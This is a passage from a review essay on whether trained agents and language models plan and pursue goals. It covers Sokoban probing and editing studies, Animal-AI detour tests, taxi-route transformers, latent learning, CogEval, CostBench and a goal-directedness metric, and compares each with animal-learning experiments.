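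The researchers also ran a kind of route-blocking test by adding a wall in the middle of a level. In five published examples, the decoded route changed within a few steps to go around the wall, although the network's weights were fixed. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed in three of five examples. In the other two it stayed the same, much as Thorndike's chickens ignored a new shortcut after long practice with a detour. These are selected examples in specially built levels, reported without success rates.

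In October 2026, Du and Chung reported in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* that AI research agents had rediscovered most of these findings, averaging 8.33 of 11 over three runs. The agents had the research question and a trained Sokoban network, but no internet access. They did better at decoding than at editing, and they missed that the network plans in both directions.

### Which parts of the plan matter

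Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested a similar network on much harder levels. They compared how well each probe predicted the future with how often an edit based on it changed the agent's behaviour as intended. The prediction score, F1, penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and 100 is perfect. The best-case figure counts an edit as successful if any of the alternatives worked:

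| What the probe predicts | F1 | Successful edits, average | Successful edits, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent's steps | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box predicts slightly better than the probe for the agent's steps, but editing either feature has little effect. The next target is the closest thing to a goal in the table, and editing it has the smallest effect.

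Differences between the experiments may explain why the figure for the agent's steps is so much lower than Bush and colleagues' success rates of over 90%. Bush and colleagues edited many squares in levels with two routes, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square in levels with many routes. This left the old plan in the rest of the network's activity, and when the editing stopped, the network usually returned to a better plan.

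Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the network's plan without probes. In 59 of its 96 channels, which they called path channels, a high activation on a square meant that a box or the agent would later move from there in a particular direction. When they stopped the path channels from carrying information from one step to the next, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. It fell by 41.3% when they did this to 37 randomly chosen path channels, and by 10.5% when they did it to the 37 other channels.

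The most successful edits, with a success rate of about 99%, were to channels that held only the agent's next move. An edit can therefore control behaviour almost perfectly without changing a plan or a goal. To show that a network uses a plan, researchers have to edit information about later moves and check that the moves leading up to them change to fit.

The 2025 study also found that the network builds its routes using weights that extend a path one square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. Obstacles produce negative activations that spread back along a path and erase it, so another path can replace it. This would explain how the network can respond to a new wall without relearning. The weights contain part of a transition model, although the network was trained with a model-free algorithm.

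As far as anyone has found, the network lacks a representation of how good each plan is. The 2024 study looked for one without success and tentatively concluded that the network improves its plan step by step instead of comparing the values of complete plans. Bush and colleagues hold that planning requires evaluating plans, but their evidence for evaluation is that the network abandons routes that won't work. This shows that the network is sensitive to whether a plan is possible, which a route-blocking test measures, but not that it is sensitive to what the plan's outcome is worth.

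### Decodable and used

A goal representation is decodable if a probe can read it from a network's activations, and used if the network relies on it to choose actions. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) gives an example of the difference. A program that always produces 0, 2, 4, 6 may have internal states from which a probe could predict many later numbers, but it doesn't need to plan. Similarly, a probe might decode "will reach the red room" from an agent that has only a habit of turning left, because turning left always leads there.

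*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) recommends first checking whether a probe still works, without retraining, when the input changes. A probe that passes this check may still decode information that the network doesn't use. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), probes could decode the path from a maze-solving network, but removing the directions they identified had only weak effects, or about the same effect as removing random ones. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites an earlier study of language models in which a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the information mattered. The same caution applies to the plans that Arghal and colleagues decoded from a language model.

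Behavioural tests have the opposite weakness. An agent may take the right detour while relying on something other than the goal that researchers have decoded. Combining the two kinds of evidence gives four cases:

| Does an edit redirect the agent as predicted? | Does behaviour adapt to a new value or route? | What the results support |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Goal-directed control that probably uses the edited representation |
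| Yes | No | The agent uses the representation, but it may be out of date, or hold only a position or the next move |
| No | Yes | Flexible control that relies on something else, or on another copy of the same information |
| No | No | No evidence of goal-directed control; the agent may have a habit, lack the ability, or have received no information about the change |

A failed edit is weak evidence in either of the last two cases, because the edit may have been too small or in the wrong place. An edit that is too large can disrupt the whole network. Bush and colleagues found that success rates fell when they added the vectors at too high a strength.

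The Sokoban agent comes closest to the first case, but only for routes. The experimenters never made a target worthless to see whether the agent would stop pushing boxes there. The cheese network partly passes the editing test, but Mini and colleagues didn't change the cheese's value either.

Even with two positive results, the edited representation and the flexible behaviour might be unrelated. An experiment in Sokoban could test the link. Researchers would add a wall to block a box's route, then keep writing the old route into the network's activations. If the agent still pushed the box round the wall, its flexibility would have to come from something other than the decoded plan. If it kept trying the blocked route, but found the detour when the researchers held another box's route fixed instead, its flexibility would depend on that plan.

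## Goals never trained and routes never taken: tests of trained transformers and simulated animals, from 2019

The Sokoban agents had practised on huge numbers of puzzles before being tested. An agent with that much practice may have a ready response to every common obstacle, so a successful detour is weak evidence that it worked out a route. One remedy is to keep the test tasks secret until training is over, as the organisers of the 2019 Animal-AI Olympics competition did with tasks borrowed from animal psychology.

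### Detours in a simulated arena

Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019) describe the simulation in *The Animal-AI Environment*. The agent is a ball in a fenced arena 40 times as wide as itself. It sees through one camera and can roll forwards or backwards and turn. Green balls stand for food. The agent loses a little reward with every step, which gives it a reason to hurry, as hunger does for a rat. Experimenters can add walls, ramps, boxes and tubes, some of them transparent.

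These parts are enough to rebuild the transparent cylinder in which 36 species looked for food. If the agent starts facing the side of the cylinder, it has to turn away from the food and go round to an open end. Competitors could train their agents on any arrangement of objects but didn't see the 300 test tasks until the competition was over.

Keeping the tests secret matters because practice on one layout transfers poorly to others. Beyret and colleagues trained an agent on mazes with a two-by-two grid of rooms until it solved 99% of them. It then solved 78% of three-by-three mazes, 55% of scrambled ones and 41% of circular ones. A second agent, trained only among randomly placed walls, solved 39% of the circular mazes, so the first agent's maze training gave it almost no advantage there.

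Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, gave 40 of the tasks to 52 children aged six to ten and compared them with 30 of the competition's agents. The two groups did about equally well at basic navigation, but the agents were significantly worse at detours. However, the children had years of experience getting around obstacles, while the agents' only experience was in the arena. Shanahan and Mitchell (2022), in *Abstraction for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make this point about a tool-use task in which the food sits on a tall pillar. No agent solved it, while 42% of the children knocked the food down with a box, although their tutorial levels had no pillars. The comparison shows that children can apply old experience to a new problem, but not whether the agents failed because they lacked a goal representation or experience.

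Training on the test tasks didn't help DreamerV3 much. In an updated account with the same title, *The Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2023) trained it for 25 million steps, eventually on one version of every task. It would have come 25th out of 64 in the competition. It beat random movement on four of the ten levels, but not on the level with obstacles. More training or a better order of tasks might have improved its score.

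A simple hand-written program would have come 27th. It heads for any food it can see and, when stuck, swerves left or right at random until it is moving again. It can get round a wall by luck, a kind of success Köhler refused to count. The environment records the agent's position at every step, so researchers could check for the continuous path that Köhler required.

*A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) tested the language models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on the tasks the children had done. Each model received a picture, wrote a short script of turns and movements for the ball, and received the next picture once the script had finished. The models solved some of the easiest tasks. On the obstacle level they did poorly, about as well as the competition's agents and much worse than the children. When the prompt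 included a worked example, GPT-4o's score on that level rose to the lower end of the children's range.

These models are now more than two years old, and some of their failures came from poor steering. They often aimed slightly off and rolled past the food. A model that turned all the way round in one command never saw food that lay off to the side. The prompt also included a warning about transparent walls and instructions for dealing with obstacles, so success wouldn't have shown that a model had worked out the detour unaided.

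### Taxi routes through Manhattan

An agent that only has to name the next turn doesn't need to know how to steer. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on taxi journeys in Manhattan. Their map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each training example gave the start and destination of a real taxi ride, followed by a list of compass directions from one to the other. The researchers generated three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths (to imitate traffic), and random walks. They trained a separate model on each kind.

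The models could then give directions between pairs of places that had never appeared together in training. Between 96% and 99% of their routes were valid, and the model trained on shortest paths found the shortest route 97% of the time.

The researchers then forced the models off their routes. At each step there was a fixed chance that they would replace the model's chosen turn with another legal one, picked at random. They made sure that the destination was still within reach, and the model had to carry on from wherever it now was. The table shows how many routes were valid:

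| Training routes | No forced turns | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The first model's training examples had about 41 items each. If the test routes were similar in length, a 1% chance of a forced turn at each step would put at least one forced turn into about a third of them. The share of failed routes rose from 1% to 31%, so a single forced turn seems usually to have been enough to make a route fail.

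Earlier researchers had tested such models by checking whether the next move they produced was legal, and all three models passed that test almost perfectly. Vafa and colleagues explain the test's flaw with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a model that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal next move in more than 99% of positions, because a column is hardly ever full. Only a long run of moves would reveal that the model ignores the board.

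Many intersections allow the same turns, so a model that confuses two of them can keep producing legal turns for some time. The mistake shows only when the model reaches a turn that exists on one route but not the other. On ordinary trips it may never reach such a turn, because it can get to the destination by following the familiar pattern of a shortest path.

Vafa and colleagues therefore looked at longer sequences. They gave each model two different routes to the same intersection, both bound for the same destination, and checked whether it accepted the same continuations after each. A perfect score is 1. The random-walk model scored 0.50, the shortest-path model 0.10 and the traffic model 0.05. The continuations each model accepted therefore depended on the route taken, even though a linear probe could read the current intersection from its activations more than 90% of the time.

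Besides training on a different type of route, the random-walk model learned from 91 million examples and had 1.5 billion weights, compared with 2.9 million examples and 89 million weights for the shortest-path model. Size alone can't explain the difference in results, because the traffic model was as large as the random-walk model but as fragile as the shortest-path model. The traffic model had a third as many examples as the random-walk model, though, so the amount of data may have mattered. In the board game Othello, a model trained on artificially generated games also coped with forced moves, while one trained on championship games failed immediately.

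Even the random-walk model hasn't passed a full route-blocking test, because the test counted any legal route to the destination as a success, however roundabout. A forced turn also leaves every street open, so the model could sometimes go back to its old route. When the researchers drew a street map from the model's directions, it included streets labelled north-west that ran east. When they instead used correct directions with random errors added at the model's error rate, the map was much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors alone don't explain the model's faults.

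### Maps and routes in small transformers

Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, looked inside networks for the cause of a similar difference. They trained several copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on four-by-four grids of places. The places had new two-letter names in every example, so a model couldn't memorise a map and had to work out the layout from the walk in its context.

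The foraging model learned to predict the next steps of random walks. A second model was given a walk that visited each of the 16 places once, and then had to write the shortest path between two of them. A third began as a copy of the second and was trained further to find shortest paths when given random walks of 10 to 50 steps.

GPT-2 processes its input in 12 layers. The researchers picked a layer and, just before it, erased everything the network held at the earlier direction words, such as "north" and "east". They left the place names and the most recent direction intact. If the remaining layers still depend on those words, the model should fail.

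The researchers tested the foraging model on loops, such as a walk one step north, west, south and east, and the model had to name the place where the walk ended. With loops of 4 to 12 steps, it almost always failed if the researchers erased the direction words before an early layer, and always succeeded if they waited until layer 8. By that layer, a probe could also read the coordinates of each place quite accurately. The network therefore seems to turn the list of moves into a set of positions, after which it no longer needs the list. For a shorter trip of one step out and back, the network only has to reverse its last move, which it can do by the second layer.

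The shortest-path models relied on the direction words to some extent in every layer, with no such turning point, although erasing the words did less harm in later layers. Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that these models keep adding up turns and never settle on a map. The difference resembles Tolman's distinction between broad and strip-like maps.

It also fits how the models performed on larger grids. On a five-by-five grid, the foraging model still predicted a valid next step 98.3% of the time. The original shortest-path model found 3.6% of the straight routes from one edge to the other, which are one step longer than any straight route in its training. The third model found 78% of them, because exploratory data had improved its performance without changing its basic method, which depended on the direction words as much as the second model's did.

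The 98.3% is a next-step score, so it has the weakness that Vafa and colleagues identified. The loops are better evidence because each has only one right answer. But the models had different tasks, which complicates comparing them. The foraging model had to name a place, while the others had to write a route, which consists of directions. That may be why they needed the direction words for longer.

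The foraging model also never had a goal. It has something like a map, but unlike Tolman's rats, it never had to use the map to reach a location.

### Objects that an agent has only passed

Lampinen and colleagues adapted latent learning for artificial agents. Their agents move through mazes of small rooms and see only the five-by-five patch of squares around them. Each maze contains 20 objects. A cue names one of them, such as the blue pyramid, and the agent has to go to it. In each maze, 15 of the objects serve as goals during training. The agent often passes the other five but never has to go to them.

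The five untrained objects differ from maze to maze, so an agent can learn what the cue for a red sphere means in one maze even if the red sphere is never a goal in another. The researchers also tested the agents on the 15 trained objects from new starting points. An agent that reaches those objects but can't find the red sphere has learned to navigate the maze only to the goals it was trained on.

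They trained two kinds of agent. One learned by reinforcement from images, in 3,072 mazes of 49 rooms each, and had to reach five objects one after another on every run. The other learned by imitation, predicting the moves of perfect routes through 100 mazes of 25 rooms each, which it saw as grids of text characters. Both also had to reproduce or predict their observations, so during training they couldn't ignore the objects they passed.

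Both kinds of agent did much worse with the five untrained objects than with the others. Even when they succeeded, they may not have remembered where the object was, because an agent can come across it by exploring.

Lampinen and colleagues then trained and tested agents with records of relevant earlier runs in their context. This significantly improved the success of both kinds of agent with the untrained objects, but they still did far worse than with the trained ones.

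The researchers gave the imitation agent a lot of help. They knew which object it was looking for and chose only records of runs through the same maze that started at or near the agent's own starting place and either had the object as their goal or passed it on the way. The agent could have made some progress just by copying an old run until the object came into view. An agent without this help would have to find the right record among thousands.

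Records helped only agents that had learned how to use them. Reinforcement agents that practised with one goal per run, instead of five in a row, still failed to reach the untrained objects, as did agents trained in only 100 mazes. Reaching several goals in one maze seems to teach an agent to find the next object using what it saw on the way to the previous one, and it can then use an old record in the same way.

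### Why stored information can be unusable

The maze results don't show whether the agents had stored the objects' positions. Lampinen and colleagues answered the same question for another kind of fact with a simpler experiment. They trained a model on 4,096 codebooks, each matching 40 input symbols with output symbols. The training data included every codebook's full definition and exercises in encoding messages with it, but the exercises for some codebooks never used certain entries.

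After training, the model could recite those entries when given the codebook's name, and it could encode with them when the definition was in its context. But when it had to encode with them from memory, its accuracy was close to zero.

This happens because training changes the weights to reduce the error on the answers required in each example. Suppose an agent passes the red sphere on its way to the blue pyramid. Training makes the right moves more likely when the cue is "blue pyramid", and may help the agent predict that the sphere will come into view. But the error on this example doesn't depend on what the agent would do if the cue were "red sphere", so nothing connects that cue with the moves that lead to the sphere.

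A record in the context avoids the problem, because the network can look for the sphere in the record and work out its moves from there, as it has practised with many other objects. In the codebook experiment, models with the right records encoded the untrained entries very well, but only if their training had included examples containing both a definition and a message. Without such examples, their accuracy was about 6%.

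The networks without records resemble a learner with stored values, whose knowledge is tied to the rewards it was earning at the time. Instead of supplying records, researchers could train the network on extra examples that show what an old run implies for other goals, much as Dyna-Q uses replay to prepare for later choices. Lampinen and colleagues point out that someone would then have to guess which goals will matter. They think the brain relies partly on memories of particular events. The hippocampus helps to store such memories, and in some experiments, though not all, rats with damage to it show no latent learning.

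The problem doesn't arise if the designer builds in a map. *When Remembering and Planning Are Worth It* (Madani, Burns and colleagues, 2026) compared hand-designed agents that had to find food every day in a grid where some barriers moved overnight. The best agents remembered what they had met, made a map from it and planned a new route whenever the old one failed. In the hardest grids, they needed less than a twentieth as many steps as a simple agent that moved towards the smell of food and sometimes at random. The advantage held only while the barriers didn't move too much and the agents could keep track of where they were. Madani and colleagues had decided what their agents should store and in what form, whereas Lampinen and colleagues' networks had to learn this from examples that never required it.

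### Training language models without rewards

Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, report that language models show latent learning. Their experiment has two stages, like Blodgett's and Tolman's. In the usual reinforcement learning for maths problems, a model writes several answers to a question, and training makes the correct ones more likely and the others less so. In the unrewarded first stage, nobody checks the answers, and training treats them all as equally good and makes each one more likely, within limits that keep the model close to its original behaviour. The second stage adds rewards.

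The table shows average scores on six sets of maths problems:

| Model | Before training | Unrewarded only | Rewarded only | Unrewarded, then rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 7.8 | 12.1 | 22.2 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3B | 17.8 | 25.8 | 39.1 | 39.5 |
| Llama 8B | 9.4 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.5 | 30.9 | 32.4 | 35.5 |
| Qwen 3B | 40.1 | 42.8 | 43.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.8 | 55.6 |

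All six models improved without rewards, and all six ended slightly higher, by 0.4 to 3.1 points, if they had gone through the unrewarded stage first. The advantage was uneven. Llama 3B scored lower on three of the six sets and came out ahead mainly because it solved about two more problems on each of two very short tests.

The experiment's schedule resembles Blodgett's and Tolman's, but its unrewarded stage gives the learner less new information. A rat in an unrewarded maze sees new corridors and dead ends, whereas the model sees only the questions and its own answers, so it can't find out which answers are right. Training at this stage strengthens what the model already tends to write. It raised Llama 8B's score on one set of school-level maths problems from 23.0% to 64.4%. The model could probably solve many of these problems beforehand, and may only have become more consistent or better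 at setting out its answers. Xiong and colleagues' mathematical explanation also assumes that the answers the model comes to favour tend to be the better ones.

Blodgett's rats improved sharply only once they found food, whereas the language models improved during the unrewarded stage, on the same kind of problem they faced later. The models' goal never changed, so they never had to use something they had learned incidentally.

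Xiong and colleagues' results are therefore evidence that practice without rewards can help later training, but not that the models showed latent learning in Tolman's sense. The team also trained models to operate computer and phone screens, and those tasks would suit a test closer to Tolman's. A model could explore an unfamiliar app without a task, then have to find a setting it had seen but not used. Researchers would compare it with a copy that had explored a different app for as long.

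## Revaluation and blocked routes for language models, from 2023

Animals and game-playing agents learn a maze by moving through it, but a language model can read a description of one. An experimenter can describe the layout, the rewards and a later change in a few sentences, then ask for the best first move. Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) adapted human planning experiments as text in *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*. The original experiments had used only pictures and videos. CogEval is their general procedure for testing a cognitive ability in language models, and it requires several versions of each task and repeated runs.

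### Six rooms in a prompt

In the simplest problem, a lobby has doors to rooms 1 and 2. Room 1 leads to room 3 and then to room 5, where a chest holds 10 dollars. Room 2 leads to room 4 and then to room 6, where a chest holds 50. The model has to say which room to choose from the lobby to make the most money. A further message then changes something:

| Change | What the message adds | Right answer |
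|---|---|---|
| None | – | Room 2 |
| Reward revaluation | Someone placed in room 3 goes on to find 100 dollars in room 5; someone placed in room 4 finds the usual 50 in room 6 | Room 1 |
| Transition revaluation | Room 3 now leads to room 6, and room 4 to room 5 | Room 1 |
| Shortcut | A new door in the lobby leads to room 7, which leads directly to room 6 | Room 7 |
| Detour | A new room 7 leads through room 8 to room 6, and the usual door to room 6 is blocked | Room 7 |

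As in the human experiments, the two revaluation messages describe only what happens from room 3 or room 4 onwards, so the model has to infer what this means for rooms 1 and 2.

The shortcut question is less well posed because it asks which room leads to the most money, and room 2 still leads to the same 50 dollars, though by a longer route.

### What GPT-4 scored, and what guessing would score

Momennejad and colleagues used six maps, from this one to networks of 21 places, and sometimes replaced the rooms with people who know each other. The table shows the average share of correct answers for three of their models:

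| Condition | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best reward, nothing changed | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Reward revaluation | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Transition revaluation | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Policy revaluation | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Shortcut through a new door | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| Detour through new rooms | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Detour that includes teleporting | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.23 |

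GPT-4 scored only 0.58 before anything changed and about the same after most of the changes, so many of its errors probably have nothing to do with adjusting to a change. The original experiments tested people only after they had shown signs of learning the layout. An equivalent score for a model would count only the runs in which it had already solved the unchanged problem.

Guessing could also produce many of these scores. In the six-room problem, picking room 1 or room 2 at random is right half the time. A model that always switches to the other room when it reads about a change would get both revaluation questions right without knowing where any door leads. A model that always picks the room it has just read about would choose room 7, which is correct for both the shortcut and the detour.

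Guessing would score much lower on larger maps and on questions that ask for a whole route. The averages combine all map sizes and question types, so it isn't clear what score would show understanding. LLaMA's low scores don't make this clearer, because a model that gives no usable answer scores zero.

CogEval has no equivalent of the control blocks in the human experiments, because all its changes call for a new answer. Adding a message that room 5 now holds 20 dollars instead of 10, or that the new room 7 leads to an empty cupboard, would have been enough to catch a model that gives a new answer after any change.

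GPT-4 scored low on policy revaluation, where the later choices have to change as well as the first one. This may have been a harder problem, because it needs a map with further choices beyond the first. The low score could also mean that GPT-4 uses something like a successor representation, but such a learner should also do worse with changed routes than with changed rewards. GPT-4 instead scored higher on a version of transition revaluation in which doors led to different places by chance (0.73) than on reward revaluation. Claude also did better with changed routes than with changed rewards.

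### Maps with clusters

The clearest failures came on maps made of dense clusters of places, with few links between clusters. When GPT-4 had to find the shortest path to a place one cluster away, it failed in all 30 runs at the least random setting and succeeded in no more than 10% of runs at the other two settings. It invented connections, went round in loops or took unnecessarily long routes. Yet it could correctly list which places were directly connected.

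Momennejad and colleagues think that the small maps are easier because their prompts spell out every route in full. After a change, the model only has to alter one link in a route it has just read. The prompts for the clustered maps give only the direct connections, so the model has to put the routes together itself. The shape of the map accounted for more of the variation in scores than the choice of model or the kind of change.

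They also gave GPT-4 a description of breadth-first search, which checks every place one step away, then every place two steps away, and so on. The description helped GPT-4 find paths within a cluster. It helped only slightly with paths to the next cluster, and at only one of the three settings.

Momennejad and colleagues concluded that language models had no planning ability without extra help. The results on the clustered maps support this for the models of 2023, at least for routes that the prompt doesn't spell out. But GPT-4 failed on those maps before anything had changed, so the results show that it failed to find a route, not that it ignored a new value or a closed path.

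### Reading about a change

Momennejad and colleagues acknowledge that people in the original experiments learned the layout gradually, one place at a time. They think a written description makes up for this, because the model still has to identify the goal and work out how to reach it. That is a good reason to use the prompts to test planning, but they test habit poorly.

A rat in a devaluation experiment has pressed its lever hundreds of times, whereas GPT-4 has chosen room 2 at most once before it wrongly answers "room 2" after the change. The experiment has therefore given GPT-4 no chance to form a habit. The mistake more likely comes from misreading the layout or repeating an answer that is still in the text.

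A closer equivalent would let the model choose between rooms 1 and 2 over many trials and show it what each choice earned. The model would then visit rooms 3 and 4 separately, with changed rewards, before choosing again from the lobby without seeing the result. Schulz and Scheuber's "told copy" would be a suitable comparison.

### A planner built from several copies of GPT-4

Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023), in *Improving Planning with Large Language Models*, tried to fix these failures by dividing the work among several copies of GPT-4, each with its own instructions. On the map tasks, one copy proposed steps, another rejected steps that broke the rules, a third estimated how far each resulting place was from the goal, and a fourth decided when the planner had arrived. An outer program used them to search two steps ahead. The journal version, *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to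 improve planning with LLMs* (2025), justifies the design on the grounds that language models can often do each of these jobs separately but struggle to coordinate them.

They chose a clustered map that had been hard for GPT-4. The planner had to take the shortest path to the larger of two rewards without passing through the room with the smaller one. For the detour test, one door was locked and a new one opened elsewhere. For reward revaluation, the amounts in the two reward rooms changed. Each test had 13 starting places:

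| Method | Nothing changed | Detour | Reward revaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 54% | 54% | 31% |
| GPT-4 with worked examples | 91% | 38% | 54% |
| GPT-4 with worked examples that show the reasoning | 91% | 69% | 54% |
| Modular planner | 100% | 85% | 48% |

The planner clearly helped with detours but not with changed rewards. This could be because the copy that rejects illegal steps can catch an attempt to use the locked door but not a move towards the wrong reward, which breaks no rule about which rooms are connected.

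The worked examples, which showed solutions on the original map, may have had an effect similar to that of practice. They raised GPT-4's score on that map from 54% to 91% but lowered its detour score from 54% to 38%. If GPT-4 was copying parts of the example routes, it would do badly once a door on them closed. But the detour scores differ by only two problems out of 13, and the same kind of examples improved GPT-4's score when the rewards changed.

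These results are now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-4 dates from 2023 and later models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. There seem to be no comparable CogEval results for the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, so evidence about them comes from related tasks.

### Tools that fail or change price

A language model agent reaches its goals by calling tools, such as a search function or a booking system. If a tool stops working partway through a task, the agent faces something like a blocked route. *CostBench* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of travel-planning tasks built around such events.

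In the main version, the agent has to complete five steps in order, from working out what the user wants to making a final choice. Each step has its own tool, with a random price between 15 and 25. Other tools combine several neighbouring steps for the sum of their prices, plus or minus a random amount. Suppose the first two steps cost 20 each and a combined tool does both for 37. Using it saves 3 but rules out a tool that combines the second and third steps, which might have saved more, so the agent has to compare whole plans to find the cheapest sequence.

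When nothing changed, GPT-5 found the cheapest sequence in 95.5% of these tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 83.7% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 59.8%. GPT-4o completed 90.3% of the tasks but found the cheapest sequence in only 13.7%, slightly more than a simple greedy rule did (10.8%). As with route efficiency in a maze, an agent's success rate is a poor measure of whether it took the best route.

Qian and colleagues then introduced four kinds of disruption in the middle of a task:

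| Disruption | Announced in a message? | Nearest equivalent in a maze |
|---|---|---|
| A tool stops working | Yes | A blocked path |
| The user changes a preference | Yes | A different outcome becomes the valuable one |
| All the prices change | No | Every path becomes easier or harder |
| Some combined tools disappear | No | A blocked path |

The disruptions always leave some way to finish the task. The agent can read the current tools and prices at every step, but some changes are unannounced. In reinforcement learning terms, a new price changes the reward function, because a cost is a negative reward, but the final travel recommendation is worth as much as before. The change of preference is closer to devaluing a rat's food, because a hotel that suited the user's old wishes may now be worth nothing to them.

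On the hardest tasks, GPT-5's rate of exact matches was below 75% without any disruption and fell to about 35% when the prices changed. GPT-5 may have stuck to its original plan, or it may have noticed the new prices and miscalculated. An agent that replans but chooses a sequence that costs one unit more than the cheapest fails this measure, just like one that ignores the change.

The agent sees the price of each action as it goes, so this isn't an extinction test. The test also doesn't reveal habits, because the prices are new in every task and the agent has no well-practised sequence to repeat. A control in which prices change but the original plan remains the cheapest would show how much of the drop comes from the disturbance itself.

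### Separating effort from ability

Low scores in all of these tests could reflect a lack of ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to remove ability from the score. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it by comparing what an agent achieves with what it could have achieved:

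GD = (E[R] − E[R₀]) / (E[R*] − E[R₀])

E[R] is the agent's average result on the task, E[R₀] is the average result of acting at random, and E[R*] is the best average result possible for an agent with the same capabilities. A score of 1 means the agent made full use of its capabilities, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

The difficult part is estimating E[R*]. Everitt and colleagues did this by testing the parts of a task separately. In one task, the agent had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but the measurements were noisy. In a separate test, the agent only had to report the height of one block, which showed how accurately it could measure. The researchers then simulated an agent that made errors of this size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest.

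Suppose that random towers average 15 centimetres, and that an agent's measuring skill should allow it to reach 16.8. If its towers average 16.2, it scores 1.2/1.8, or 0.67. A second agent whose towers also average 16.2 scores 1 if it measures so poorly that 16.2 is the most it could expect.

Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did four block-building tasks in spring 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfalls were small enough to be due to chance. All the models took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but started building without taking them.

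The models ranked similarly by score across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a stable tendency. This ranking differed from the ranking by performance. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified set of towers, but no better than other models when it also had to plan them, so its score was lower. Longer prompts didn't explain the shortfall.

The method assumes that an agent tries harder on a small task than on a large one, and that it knows how to combine the parts. It also counts only the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, so a model that stops measuring early could be giving up some height to keep its answer short. That behaviour would still be goal-directed by the belief and desire criteria from animal psychology, but for a different mixture of goals.

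A high score also does not rule out habit. An agent that always measures every block ten times could score 1 and keep measuring after tall towers had become worthless. Everitt and colleagues raise a similar problem with another of their metrics, the number of times a model measures a block. Some models got stuck repeating the same command, which would look like persistence.

One of their experiments comes closer to devaluation. They told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. Encouragement improved the towers and discouragement made them worse, especially with five blocks, though the encouraged model fell well short of what it could do. Performance therefore depended partly on the stated value of the result. But a discouraging remark might make a model less careful about everything. A better test would give the model two goals and tell it that just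 one of them no longer matters, much as Adams and Dickinson made rats dislike one of two foods.

The same approach could help interpret CostBench results. When prices change partway through a task, researchers could give a fresh copy of the agent the same half-finished task with only the new prices. If the copy found the cheapest way to finish and the original didn't, the original would have had the ability but failed to revise its plan.

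### A language model in a grid

Misreading the environment can hide an agent's goal, just as limited ability can. An agent may head for the right place but make wrong moves because it is mistaken about where the walls are. Arghal and colleagues therefore studied both the behaviour and the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released for anyone to run.

The model had to reach a goal square in grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, some open and others like mazes. Before each move, it received the whole grid as text, with symbols for the walls, the goal and its own position. On the smallest grids, 97.3% of its moves were the best available, compared with 78.7% on the largest. It made no mistakes on grids without inner walls, but only 66.6% of its moves were the best available on the most maze-like ones.

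Arghal and colleagues then rotated or reflected each of 300 grids, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes significantly affected the model's success or accuracy. They conclude that its behaviour depends on the task and not on incidental features of a grid.

But this comparison could miss a simple bias. If the goals lie in all directions across the original grids, a model that prefers to move right will do worse on some rotated grids and better on others, so its average will stay the same. Checking whether each move rotates with the grid would reveal more. The test also resembles route-blocking less than it may seem to, because the model hasn't practised a path on the original grid that a rotation could disrupt.

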